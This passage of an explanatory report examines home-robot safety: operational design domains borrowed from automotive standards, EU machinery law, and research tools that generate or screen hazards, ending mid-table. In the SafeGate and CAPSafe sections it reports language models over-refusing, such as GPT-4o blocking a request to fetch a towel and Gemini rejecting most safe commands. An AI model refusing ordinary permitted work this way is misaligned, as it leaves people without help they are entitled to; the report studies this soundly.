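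For MIRAS, the formula gives $6\times16/6=16$, which would mean that nothing was left to find. This is hard to believe because the formula assumes that the two searches are independent and that every hazard is equally easy to find, whereas both analyses belonged to the same project and concentrated on the robot's tasks. Dogramadzi and colleagues had criticised an earlier publication on MIRAS for recording no hazards from things unrelated to the task. Guiochet's later list includes bystanders and medical staff, but not rugs, cables or pets.

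Dogramadzi and colleagues also explain why a second list could matter legally. In Britain, a maker whose robot injures someone can defend itself by showing that the harm was not foreseeable, that further protection was not reasonably practicable, or that the harm lay outside its responsibility. The first defence is difficult to make if four newcomers can find the hazard in under two hours.

Repeating the analysis would not take much work. Each study takes less than half a month of one analyst's time, so ten independent HAZOP-UML analyses of the same home robot would take under five months of analyst time, plus the experts' time to check them. Comparing the results would show how much the analysts agree and which hazards only one of them noticed.

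## What is an operational design domain, and can one be written for a home?

Before Dogramadzi and colleagues looked for hazards in their robot waiter, they assumed it would encounter no stairs and its cups would have lids. Makers of self-driving cars rely on similar assumptions, but they write them into a specification called the operational design domain (ODD), and the car has to stay within it. A home robot with an ODD would have to work safely only under the conditions stated there. That is much easier than being safe in every home, but a family may not live under those conditions.

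### The definition from road traffic

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from J3016, a standard on automated driving by the American engineering association SAE International. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces the standard's definition of an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, takes the same definition from the joint specification ISO/SAE PAS 22736.

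J3016 has six levels of automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* that the ODD matters most from level 3 upwards, where the system does all the driving. A level 4 car, for example, might drive itself only in one district or in certain weather.

The maker chooses the ODD, much as the designer of the foundry cell chose the machine's limits under ISO 12100. A car may be able to drive in snow, but snow is outside its ODD unless the engineers designed the car for it.

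### How ISO 34503 describes road conditions

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually cited as ISO 34503, gives makers a common vocabulary for writing an ODD. It sorts all conditions into three groups:

| Group | What belongs to it | Example of a permitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Anything with a fixed place, such as roads, junctions, signs and bridges | Motorways only |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, dust, light and the data connection | Rain below 2.5 mm an hour |
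| Dynamic elements | Traffic, pedestrians and the vehicle itself | A speed of up to 70 km/h |

Each group branches into narrower attributes. "Drivable area", for instance, includes road type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface. A maker that names a broad attribute claims the car can handle everything under it, so an ODD that permits rain without a limit also permits cloudbursts. If the car can handle only light rain, the maker has to say so.

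The limit on one attribute can also depend on another. In one of ISO's examples, the vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h on a dry day but only 40 km/h in rain. A limit can restrict duration, such as no more than two minutes of heavy rain.

An ODD also needs a rule for anything it doesn't mention. Felske and colleagues describe the two options in OpenODD, a format from the standards association ASAM. In restrictive mode, the ODD excludes everything it doesn't list, while in permissive mode it includes everything it doesn't exclude.

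In an open world, a permissive ODD allows a home robot to pick up the rose that pops the balloon if nobody thought to forbid roses. A restrictive ODD that lists only cups, plates and laundry excludes the rose, even if the maker knows nothing about thorns. Restrictive mode therefore partly addresses the problem of unknown risk factors, but it excludes unlisted objects only if the ODD has an attribute for objects and the robot can recognise what it is about to grasp.

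### Why a limit makes a claim testable

Nobody can test the claim that a robot is safe at home, because nobody knows which homes and situations the test would have to include. A tester can check a narrower claim, such as that the robot spills nothing when carrying a closed bottle across a dry, level floor in good light with only adults in the room. The tester can set up these conditions, and a single spill would disprove the claim.

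ISO therefore calls for measurable boundaries and tests on both sides of them. The system should do its job inside the ODD and detect when it is about to leave it. Outside the ODD, it should not start, which also protects against people using it in situations it was not designed for.

An ODD also reduces the number of combinations. Suppose that the maker of a robot for the invented home with twelve risk factors permits only one value for five of them: no pets, cold objects, closed containers, a dry floor and bright light. Seven factors remain free, which leaves

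$$5^{7}=78{,}125$$

combinations. At a minute each, an expert would need less than nine months, compared with about 2,260 years for the full set.

These combinations still leave out events and behaviour. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) lists 21 behaviours for automated vehicles on motorways, in cities and in transport hubs, and crosses them with the conditions in the ODD to get families of test scenarios. The maker of a home robot would have to cross the 78,125 combinations with tasks and with whatever people in the room might do, which would raise the number again.

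### The ODD and the operational domain

The operational domain is the set of conditions a robot actually encounters, whether or not its maker planned for them. If the operational design domain (ODD) permits only adults and a toddler walks into the kitchen, the toddler's presence is part of the operational domain but outside the ODD.

ISO 34503 uses "operational domain" more broadly, for any set of operating conditions, including artificial ones in a test. For real conditions, it distinguishes the target operational domain, where the system will work, from the current operational domain, which is what surrounds the system now. FAME's glossary lists both as synonyms for the ODD. That is a mistake under ISO's definitions, and it hides the fact that accidents can happen when real conditions differ from the ones the system was designed for.

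ISO's explanation is not entirely clear either. It describes the target domain as often larger than the ODD, but a few lines later expects the ODD to be larger. A larger ODD makes sense as a requirement. For example, a city that orders driverless buses wants an ODD that covers every street on the route. In practice, the target domain is usually larger. ISO concedes that no practical ODD will cover everything that can occur in a real place, so the system also needs a safe response for when it leaves its ODD.

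### Can an ODD be infinite?

Chen and colleagues write that home robots need automated analysis to deal with an "effectively infinite operational design domain". This contradicts the usual meaning of the term, because an operational design domain is a limit. In their introduction, they instead call the operational domain infinite, which fits better. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) also describes the operational domain as potentially infinite, because traffic situations are endless, and says it can change over time.

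ISO 34503 recognises one unlimited ODD, that of a level 5 vehicle, which can operate everywhere. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), such a vehicle therefore needs no ODD definition. "Everywhere" still has limits, because in Felske and colleagues' summary of J3016, a level 5 system handles all road conditions that a human driver could manage, so nobody expects it to drive through a flooded valley. An equivalent home robot would safely do whatever a careful adult could do in any home. 1X does not claim this for NEO, which won't cook at first.

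If a maker limits the ODD, the safety analysis has to cover the conditions within that limit, and the robot must recognise when they no longer hold. If the ODD is unlimited, there are no conditions in which the robot may refuse to work, so the maker has to answer for scenarios that nobody foresaw. A maker can limit the ODD even when the operational domain is infinite. For example, robot vacuum cleaners work in homes that vary endlessly, but their makers can still decide that they will not climb stairs.

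The argument that experts cannot cope because the scenarios are "infinite" therefore overlooks the option of narrowing the ODD. Chen and colleagues could reply that an ODD has no obvious boundary when a robot accepts any spoken request. This is a good point about tasks, but the robot can still refuse requests.

### A sample ODD for a home robot

The example ODD below is for an imaginary wheeled robot with one arm that fetches things and puts them away. Its limits are guesses, not test results. The ODD is restrictive, so anything it doesn't list is excluded.

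| Group | Attribute | Permitted values | Can the robot sense a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Floor | Level and dry, with thresholds of up to 1.5 cm | Partly. It can measure a threshold, but a thin film of water looks much like polish |
| Scenery | Stairs | None, or behind a latched gate | Partly. It can detect an edge, but may not see that the gate is unlatched |
| Scenery | Free width | At least 90 cm along the whole route | Yes, for the part of the route it can see |
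| Environment | Light | At least 100 lux | Yes |
| Environment | Air | No steam or smoke | Partly. It notices that its depth camera fails, but not always why |
| Environment | Network | A reply from the server within 0.2 seconds | Yes |
| Dynamic | People | Adults who can move out of the way; no children in the room | Partly. It may miss a child behind the sofa |
| Dynamic | Pets | None in the room | Partly. It may miss a cat under a blanket |
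| No road equivalent | Objects handled | Closed or dry, up to 2 kg and 40 °C; no blades, medicines or chemicals | Partly. It can weigh a bottle, but not tell what somebody has refilled it with |
| No road equivalent | Tasks | Fetch, carry and put away; no cooking, no handing things directly to people | Partly. It can check the request, but not what the person will do with the object |

The maker could add conditions that depend on each other, as ISO allows. For example, the robot might drive at 0.6 m/s in an empty room but at 0.3 m/s if an adult is within three metres.

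This ODD rules out the soup request both because a child is in the room and because the soup is hot and in an open bowl. The soup accident in the South Korean restaurant could not have happened under it. But it also rules out a glass of water, since the glass is open. A maker who wants to permit water has to allow open containers, and then the robot must distinguish water from bleach.

Light and the network connection are the easiest attributes to sense, but they probably cause few injuries by themselves. The robot is much less reliable at detecting children and dangerous contents in containers. For example, a steel flask may feel cool on the outside but contain boiling tea. The maker could limit the robot to objects with labels it can read, such as a set of the maker's own cups, but the family would have to agree to use them.

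### What road taxonomies leave out

ISO 34503 has no group for the last two rows because a road vehicle always has the same task. Other road taxonomies have the same gap. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* describes how Mendiboure and colleagues compared several taxonomies and combined them into six categories: physical infrastructure, scenery, environmental conditions, traffic, digital infrastructure and vehicle capabilities. None of these covers the task or the load, so a road-style ODD does not distinguish a robot carrying an empty tray past a toddler from one carrying a carving knife.

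ISO lets users add attributes if they justify them and fit them into the hierarchy, so users can fill this gap. Felske and colleagues have done so for farm machines. On a farm, driving is only a means to mow, sow or harvest, and these jobs change the field while the machine is in it. The researchers therefore split scenery into the place itself and the agricultural "process". For changing conditions, they introduce variables that change value after a trigger, such as a set time or a measurable event.

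A home robot also needs rules for updating the attributes in its ODD. Its floor attribute could start as "dry", change to "wet" when the robot mops, and return to "dry" half an hour later. Without such a rule, the robot could leave its ODD by mopping the kitchen and then carry a bottle across the wet floor.

Some dangers come from how permitted objects are connected. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot asked to move a desk lamp whose cord has looped around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot touches only the lamp, but the cord drags the pitcher to the floor. An ODD that lists lamps and pitchers separately would permit both. The maker could require that no cord touches another object, but only after recognizing that cords can be a hazard.

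Earlier events can matter too. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that wipes up washable paint with a dark cloth and has to stop while rinsing the cloth. Later, somebody asks the robot to wipe a light-coloured chair. The folded cloth looks clean, and every condition in the room may be within the ODD, but the cloth can still stain the chair. If the robot had wiped up drain cleaner instead of paint, the residue could injure whoever sits down. An ODD that covers only present conditions would not exclude this, so the maker would have to add an attribute for what each cloth has touched.

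Tsai and colleagues at Berkeley argue that a home robot should keep to its safety requirements even in unfamiliar situations and when it cannot finish its task. An ODD limits the safety claim to familiar conditions, whereas their conditions are about the robot's ability to respond. The robot must still have enough information, time and control to act safely, and a faulty component must not be able to bypass the safety mechanism. These conditions apply to a kitchen and a hallway alike, but they are harder to test than the width of a corridor.

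### ODDs for other machines

*Autonomous Systems on a Leash*, from the research institute Fraunhofer, extends the SAE definition to any AI system and all the entities relevant to its work. For mobile robots, its example is an ODD with no people, hazardous substances or other machines in the work area. The paper also describes a trade-off between autonomy and the openness of the surroundings. Driverless underground trains and robots in safety cages can work alone because their surroundings are so restricted. In open surroundings, current systems are generally less automated or, like surveillance robots in public places, move very slowly.

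Felske and colleagues found two related approaches outside road driving. A mining industry group, EMESRT, describes conditions for collision warning systems, including dust, light, terrain and whether the vehicle is reversing. It also provides storyboards of situations, such as a pedestrian walking into the area, and notes that the limits depend on the site. Every home would be a separate site, but without the staff a mine has to adjust the limits.

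NATO's AMSP-06, a standard for modelling how vehicles cross terrain, can estimate how likely a vehicle is to get across under given conditions. It also records whether each piece of terrain data was measured, inferred or assumed. A robot maker could likewise distinguish a floor that the robot has just measured from one that the owner described during setup.

Felske and colleagues demonstrate their farm ODD framework on constructed examples. They derive the ODD from the machine's intended uses, requirements and capabilities, and from the results of a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Then they write scenarios for the same uses, look for gaps or contradictions between the scenarios and the ODD, and repeat until nothing changes. This can reveal a slope or crop that the engineers forgot. But an ODD cannot replace the hazard analysis, since the analysis is one of its inputs. A risk factor missing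 from both the analysis and the scenarios would probably stay missing, however often the engineers repeat the comparison.

No maker of a humanoid robot appears to have published an ODD. The closest thing is 1X's limits on its robots' ability to handle heavy, sharp or hot objects, according to *Humanoid robots and the law* by the law firm Hill Dickinson. If "hot" includes a bowl of soup, 1X's NEO should refuse the soup request. But an ODD would have to give a maximum temperature and weight. NEO can reportedly carry about 25 kg, so it is hard to guess what "heavy" means.

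Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoids for warehouses and factories, has taken the simplest approach to people, which is to keep them away from the robots. OODA Loop's *Safety still the main hurdle for humanoid robot industry, says Agility CEO* quotes Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, as saying that all humanoids currently have to work in a cell that separates them from people. NEO's planned deliveries to homes would end this separation. Agility's *The Realistic Pathway to Home* names safety, capability and cost as the three barriers to a home humanoid.

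### Would a family stay inside the limits?

A road's owner paints the lanes, posts the speed limit and puts up signs before roadworks, but nobody has that job in a home. The sample ODD excludes most of what *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) lists as typical of homes, including pets, children and cleaning chemicals.

It also takes only one breach to leave an ODD. Suppose that each of the ten attributes in the sample is within its limits 90% of the time, independently of the others. All ten are then within their limits for

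$$0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$$

or about 35% of the time. At 95% each, the result is 60%. To be available 90% of the time, the robot would need each attribute to hold about 99% of the time. No family with a toddler and a cat keeps both out of the living room that reliably.

In reality, the breaches are not independent. Children, pets, toys on the floor and noise tend to come together, for example after school. This makes the 35% too pessimistic, since several breaches in the same hour rule out less time than breaches spread over the day. But the overlap also means that the robot stops working when the parents would most like help.

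Robotics Center's *Home robot safety is all about relationships* (2026) quotes an interviewee, Lee, who calls children, visitors, pets and clutter "the baseline" for a home robot rather than edge cases. Lee adds that a domain more like a factory robot's would make the robot less useful. This is true of a robot meant to help at all hours, but it doesn't show that an operational design domain has no use in a home.

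The SAE definition allows a separate ODD for each feature. A maker could write one for tidying the living room while everyone is out and no pets are present, and another for fetching a closed bottle while adults are present. The first would exclude most ways of injuring someone and still cover a chore that many people dislike. ISO expects developers to widen or narrow an ODD in steps, so the maker could begin with the empty living room and allow more conditions as test results come in.

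Excluding people from the ODD doesn't work for tasks that involve them. A robot that helps a frail person out of bed cannot wait until the bedroom is empty, and a robot that minds a baby has to work near the baby. For these tasks, the maker has to include the most vulnerable people in the ODD, which makes the list of conditions long again.

Homes do have some advantages over roads. The robot works in the same few rooms every day, moves slowly and can ask the owner a question. NEO's owners can mark rooms as off limits, which works like the geo-fenced zones in ISO 34503. A closed door is also a boundary that both the robot and the family can recognize.

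But the robot may get little warning before it leaves its ODD. ISO wants a vehicle to predict when it will reach the boundary, early enough to react, and a car can use a map to find the end of the motorway several kilometres ahead. A toddler who comes through a door two metres away at 2 m/s reaches the soup robot in one second, and the robot needs that full second to brake gently.

### What a maker may exclude under EU law

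The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, makes it difficult for a maker to solve the problem by writing in the manual that nobody may use the robot while a child is in the room. It replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) and a document from the Northern Ireland Assembly. Some reports still give the earlier date of 14 January, including Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026), published on 5 October, but a table by the consultancy IBF Solutions shows that the EU has corrected the date.

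The regulation may not cover home robots. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that already fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and gives washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example. A robot vacuum cleaner is probably excluded too. The maker of a humanoid that folds laundry could argue either way, because the robot also runs on electricity, uses Wi-Fi and works in a home, but the regulation does not define "household appliance". The exclusion would not apply to a restaurant's serving robot, which is not for domestic use.

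Where the regulation does apply, makers must meet its safety requirements for both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, as iTeh Standards summarises. The instructions must cover such misuse too. Under a recital, an introductory passage explaining the law's purpose, makers should also take account of consumers' lack of knowledge and experience with machinery. The European Union also wants to protect domestic animals and property where appropriate, so harm to pets counts here, unlike in ISO 12100's definition of harm.

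Parents will predictably use a home robot while their child is in the room, so the maker has to assess this case even if the manual forbids it. Like ISO 12100, the regulation treats warnings as the last option, so a warning in the manual is not enough if the robot could detect the child and stop. The ODD becomes a protective measure if the robot enforces the limit itself.

Operators of road vehicles bear more of this duty. According to Felske and colleagues, OpenODD holds them responsible for using a vehicle only within its ODD. That is reasonable for a bus company with trained dispatchers, but a parent who is cooking and watching two children has no training and is unlikely to check the light level or the hallway's width before asking the robot for a bottle of milk.

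The law requires makers to consider only what they can reasonably foresee. That includes a child trying to ride on the robot, but probably not an owner tying a chainsaw to the gripper. Somebody still has to list the foreseeable cases, but makers don't have to prove that the list is complete, as they would under Chen and colleagues' argument.

### Robots that change after the sale

Under another recital of the Machinery Regulation, the risk assessment should include software updates that the maker foresees at the time of sale. It should also include risks from intended changes in the machine's behaviour as it works with varying levels of autonomy. If the regulation covers NEO, 1X should therefore assess in advance the abilities it plans to add through updates.

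An unplanned change can count as a "substantial modification" if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and also requires significant new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change must carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a product meets the safety requirements. For example, the original assessment would no longer be enough if an update let the sample robot carry hot drinks and this required a new protective device that changed the existing safety controls.

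The rules are stricter for some systems that learn. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of product that an outside body must assess, including safety components with fully or partially "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning.

Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour". The term could cover only software that keeps learning in the home, or it could also include a child detector that the maker trained on images and then left unchanged. The difference is important for the ODD because, if the detector changes after the sale, earlier tests at the boundary between "adults only" and "child in the room" may no longer reflect how it behaves.

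Since 27 July 2026, the technical requirements for high-risk AI in the EU's AI Act have also no longer applied directly to machinery, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* argues that this leaves a gap because the regulation currently has no equivalent of the AI Act's duties, such as those on data governance. EUROGIP says that the general safety requirements still apply in full and that makers can use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime. But those standards are voluntary, so until the Commission acts, a maker may have to show that its child detector is safe without having to meet any specific rule about the images used to train it.

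## Can software find the scenarios that experts miss?

Even inside an ODD, experts have to list the foreseeable dangers. Several research groups are trying to automate part of this work. Some ask a language model to generate accident scenarios from a description of the task, and others use a program to search for possible accidents in a simulated room.

### How ARGOS turns a request into a hazard

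ARGOS, the program by Chen and colleagues, starts from a short text called a seed scenario, such as "Deliver hot soup while a child is playing". A grammar parser picks out the important units, such as "child" and "delivery". A second program converts each unit into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares it with the entries in a rule base that experts wrote beforehand. If the similarity is above 0.7, ARGOS attaches the entry's physical attributes to the unit. The word "kid" can therefore receive the attributes of "child".

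ARGOS then prompts a language model with two of these factors to write an accident that they cause together. The accident must be impossible without both factors, which stops the model from adding a child to a spill that would have happened anyway. For "child" and "delivery", the model writes the accident from the soup request, in which the emergency stop itself spills the soup on the child. ARGOS can also use one factor or three, so the six factors in the table for the soup request would give 41 prompts.

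In the second stage, ARGOS looks up passages from safety standards such as ISO 13482 that resemble the hazard. It gives the language model these passages and a description of the robot's hardware, and has it write a safety requirement. The hardware in the experiments includes a head camera that cannot detect anything closer than 20 cm, a heat sensor with a range of 1.2 m, and a main control loop that runs 20 times a second. A child running at 2 m/s covers 10 cm between cycles of that loop. ARGOS also prompts the model to check whether the usual remedy would itself cause harm, and this check leads to the rule about braking gently with a hot load.

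Chen and colleagues deliberately leave the rule's maximum deceleration as a symbol, $A_{safe}$, because language models tend to invent physical values when they write detailed technical requirements. An engineer still has to find a deceleration that keeps the soup in the bowl and stops the robot before it reaches the child, and there may not be one. ARGOS's requirements are also unlikely to include a lid for the bowl, because they have to work with the robot's existing hardware.

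### How good are the scenarios?

Chen and colleagues wrote 48 seed scenarios, and ARGOS expanded them into 365 hazard scenarios, an average of 7.6 per seed. They compared these with scenarios that the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, generated from two simpler prompts. The plain prompt contained only the seed, a description of the robot and some general rules. The step-by-step prompt added instructions to list the people and objects with their weaknesses, trace the robot's movements and predict the consequences.

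Three people with technical backgrounds in safety-critical systems rated 108 of the scenarios from 1 to 10 without knowing which method had produced them. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, also acted as a judge. In the table, "long-tail risk" means how rare or hidden the hazard is, and "usefulness" means how easily an engineer could turn the scenario into a requirement.

| Method | Long-tail risk: people | Long-tail risk: model | Physical realism: people | Physical realism: model | Usefulness: people | Usefulness: model |
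|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGOS | 7.26 | 8.56 | 7.94 | 9.46 | 7.34 | 8.91 |
| Plain prompt | 6.43 | 6.24 | 6.97 | 8.88 | 6.49 | 7.21 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 5.29 | 6.66 | 7.34 | 8.84 | 5.46 | 7.45 |

ARGOS has the highest score in every column. The human raters gave step-by-step prompting low scores because it kept producing the same accident. In a scenario about delivering hot water, it listed slipping as a risk six times, and the raters called such output "correct nonsense". The model judge's scores did not reflect this problem and were even higher for step-by-step prompting than for the plain prompt.

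Chen and colleagues say the model judge scored about 1.5 points too high. The average gap in their table is 1.3 points, but the gap varies a lot between methods. For long-tail risk, the judge overrated ARGOS by 1.3 points and slightly underrated the plain prompt. As a result, ARGOS led the plain prompt by 2.32 points in the judge's scores but by only 0.83 points in people's scores.

Even that smaller lead is uncertain. If the 108 scenarios were divided equally, each method had 36, and the reported spread of scores would give the difference between two averages a standard error of about 0.57 points. A lead of 0.83 could then easily be chance. The lead of almost two points over step-by-step prompting is much more convincing. Chen and colleagues don't appear to give a figure for how well the three raters agreed.

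They also removed parts of ARGOS to see which ones mattered, and scored the resulting safety requirements with the model judge:

| Version | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Full program | 7.97 |
| Without the safety standards | 7.85 |
| Neither standards nor attributes | 7.38 |
| Standards only, without the attributes | 7.28 |

Removing the standards lowered the score by only 0.12 points, but removing the attributes lowered it by 0.69. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from the rule base that experts wrote. The step-by-step prompt asked the model to work out people's and objects' weaknesses by itself, and human raters gave the resulting scenarios the lowest scores for long-tail risk. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data surely included the fact that roses have thorns, but in these tests the model made better use of such facts when an expert had written them into the prompt.

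### A list of attributes

The rule base is also an expert list, but it contains attributes instead of scenarios. The advantage is that attributes can be combined. Chen and colleagues print 22 entries as examples, which form 231 pairs and 1,540 triples. Adding one more entry creates another 22 pairs and 231 triples without further work by the experts. But an attribute that nobody wrote down is missing from every combination, unless the language model happens to supply it.

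The seeds also already describe much of the danger. In one, a parent asks for soup at the table, and the description includes the details that the soup is hot and a child is playing. In a real kitchen, the robot's sensors or its owner would have to supply this information. ARGOS currently works from text, but Chen and colleagues plan to add models that interpret camera images.

The language model also can't add a danger of its own. The prompt forbids any object, state or event that the seed doesn't mention, except for things the task requires. The score for physical realism also depends on whether a scenario keeps to the "closed-world" constraints of its seed. If the seed doesn't mention a cat, a scenario in which one runs under the robot's wheels would break the rule and lose points. Without this rule, the model could always produce an accident by inventing an outside cause, such as an earthquake.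 But the rule also limits the search to dangers involving what the seed mentions or the task requires, even though the program is built for open-world homes.

The ratings measure the quality of the scenarios ARGOS wrote, but nobody counted the real hazards it missed. A program could score 10 for every scenario it lists and still omit a hazard that puts a child in hospital.

### A gate that checks each command

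Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, describe a program called SafeGate that looks for hazards each time somebody gives the robot a command. A language model receives the command, a description of the scene, any known facts about the person the robot is serving, and a list of the robot's abilities. It examines the task by itself, then in these surroundings, then for this person. At each level it looks for four kinds of hazard, which makes 12 cells. For the soup request, the cells might contain the following:

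| Level | Physical | Psychological | Operational | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Soup can scald | None obvious | The gripper may tilt the bowl | The soup stays hot after the robot has left |
| Surroundings | The child runs into the robot | The robot startles the child from behind | Steam blinds the depth camera | The bowl stands near the edge of the table |
| Person | The recipient has a weak grip | The recipient is afraid of the robot | The robot doesn't know how far the recipient can reach | A toddler pulls the bowl down later |

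The Macau incident would fit in the psychological column, and the consequential column covers harm that happens after the robot has finished its task correctly.

An ordinary program then matches each hazard to a template that people wrote in advance and applies fixed rules. It rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented, and asks a question if important information is missing. Otherwise it allows the command, with conditions that must hold while the robot works. The same list of hazards and unknowns always leads to the same decision, but the language model may not produce the same list every time.

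If the language model flags a hazard that has no template, SafeGate stops and prompts the user to write one. Obi and colleagues acknowledge that no hand-written library can cover every hazard in a home. Stopping is cautious, but a parent trying to feed a hungry child is unlikely to write formal safety conditions first.

The researchers tested SafeGate on a benchmark of 230 commands, some safe, some unsafe and some too ambiguous to judge without more information. They compared it with two language models working alone and two earlier programs, SELP and RoboGuard, that check commands against constraints.

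| Program | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate, using GPT-4o | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot ask |

The language models alone also stopped every unsafe command, so SafeGate's advantage over them on this benchmark is that it accepts more of the safe ones. GPT-4o alone blocked nearly half of the safe commands, including a request to fetch a towel from a shelf.

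The last column is less favourable to SafeGate. An ambiguous command might be to bring "the bottle" from the fridge to a person in the bedroom, without saying what it contains. The percentages suggest that SafeGate asked for clarification on 13 of 46 such commands and decided the other 33 by itself, although by the benchmark's labels it should have asked. Obi and colleagues say this behaviour needs more work.

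In a simulated home, SafeGate also blocked all 30 hazardous tasks, while RoboGuard allowed 28 of them. The test contained no safe tasks, so a program that refused everything would also have scored 30 out of 30. The same team wrote the first templates and supplied the benchmark, so the templates may suit the benchmark better than they would suit an unfamiliar home.

### Rating a risk is harder than describing it

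*SAFARI* (2026), by Wu, Wang and colleagues, tests whether language models can rate risks as experts do in a HARA. Its 3,000 cases come from industrial projects under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, and all concern one malfunction, in which the car produces unintended drive force.

For each case, engineers had rated how often the situation occurs, how severe the injury could be, and how well the driver or others could avoid it. A table in the standard converts these three ratings into a risk level from A to D, or into "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough. The researchers had nine language models produce the same ratings and scored the models with macro-F1, which gives rare risk levels as much weight as common ones. A perfect score is 1.

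The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.261. A program with a few fixed rules, such as assigning the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

Asking the models to reason step by step often made the ratings worse. The models rated 14.9% of the engineers' level A to C cases as QM with ordinary prompts, and 41.0% with step-by-step prompts. A manufacturer that relied on those ratings would leave out safety measures that its engineers considered necessary.

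The models also overestimate some risks. In one case, a pedestrian crosses 33 m ahead of a car that is already slowing from 40 km/h. The engineers judged this easy to control, but the model gave it the worst rating for controllability, which raised the risk level from B to D.

Wu and colleagues write that the models are generally good at describing hazardous events, but the best score they report for matching the experts' causal chain is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models may have lost some points unfairly. In one printed example, the model's answer differs from the reference partly because it omits that the road runs downhill, which the printed scenario doesn't mention either.

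Little in SAFARI applies directly to homes, where there is usually no driver to correct the robot. But a home robot's designer must also judge how severe an injury would be and whether the person could avoid it, and a toddler's chances of avoiding it are hardly easier to rate than a driver's.

### Recognising danger without avoiding it

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can tell safe household actions from unsafe ones. The researchers defined 41 causes of hazards, such as wiping a hot stove burner, and wrote rules for when each one applies. A program then changed the properties of objects in simulated homes to make an action safe or dangerous. The models classified 1,000 such actions. The best overall, Qwen3-32B, got 92.6% right. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of the unsafe actions, but also called nearly a quarter of the safe ones unsafe.

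The models then had to plan 243 whole tasks, with an average of about 22 steps, 96 objects and 12 potential hazards per scene. To heat a slice of potato in a microwave, for example, a robot has to take out a metal spoon left inside, avoid the metal plate and the spoiled potato, and close the fridge afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro completed only 35.8% of the tasks without a hazard when it was given examples of ordinary plans but no safety advice. Its score rose to 78.2% after the researchers added examples of safe plans, written safety guidelines and an instruction to review its plan. No other model exceeded 64%.

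The 78% comes from a model that had been given guidelines summarising the benchmark's hazards, which is close to having the list of dangers. A home robot would have no such summary for hazards that nobody had thought of. Qwen3-32B, which was best at judging single actions, never completed more than 31.3% of the tasks safely. Recognising that metal in a microwave is dangerous is evidently much easier than remembering to keep a spoon out of it at step 14 of a task.

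The test is easier than a real kitchen because the models receive a complete and correct description of the scene. But it counts minor faults, such as leaving a cupboard open, so an "unsafe" plan wouldn't necessarily injure anyone. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Farag and colleagues note that their rules may omit rare hazards. A model that identified a real danger outside the 41 causes would therefore not score any higher.

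### Steering a simulated person into danger

Other programs search for accidents in a simulation, where physics determines what happens next. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, put a simulated worker into models of industrial robot cells and rewarded the search program when the worker got into danger. The worker could combine six ways of walking with six positions of the upper body, which makes 36 actions. A sequence consisted of eight actions of 0.2 seconds each, so there were

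$$36^{8}\approx 2.8\times 10^{12}$$

possible sequences. The program couldn't try them all and had to choose which ones to explore. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which treats every situation as a point where the path branches into several actions. When it returns to a situation $s$ and repeats an earlier action, it picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

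Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average reward that has followed the action so far, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the situation, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the program has tried the action there. The constant $c$ sets how much the program favours actions it has rarely tried. Suppose $c=1$ and the program has visited a situation 100 times. Walking towards the robot has an average reward of 0.5 after 64 tries, so its value is $0.5+1.25=1.75$. Bending forward has an average reward of 0.1 after four tries, so its value is $0.1+5=5.1$ and the program tries it again.

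People who had not developed the method designed six cells, each with a deliberate flaw. Huck and colleagues ran the guided search ten times per cell, with up to 320 tries per run, and compared it with choosing actions at random. The search succeeded when the worker touched the robot while it was moving fast enough to exceed the force limits for the body part touched.

| Flaw in the cell | Average tries: guided | Average tries: random | Runs that missed it: guided | Runs that missed it: random |
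|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is within reach of a feed opening | 16 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| A sensor mat doesn't cover the sides | 132 | 203 | 1 | 4 |
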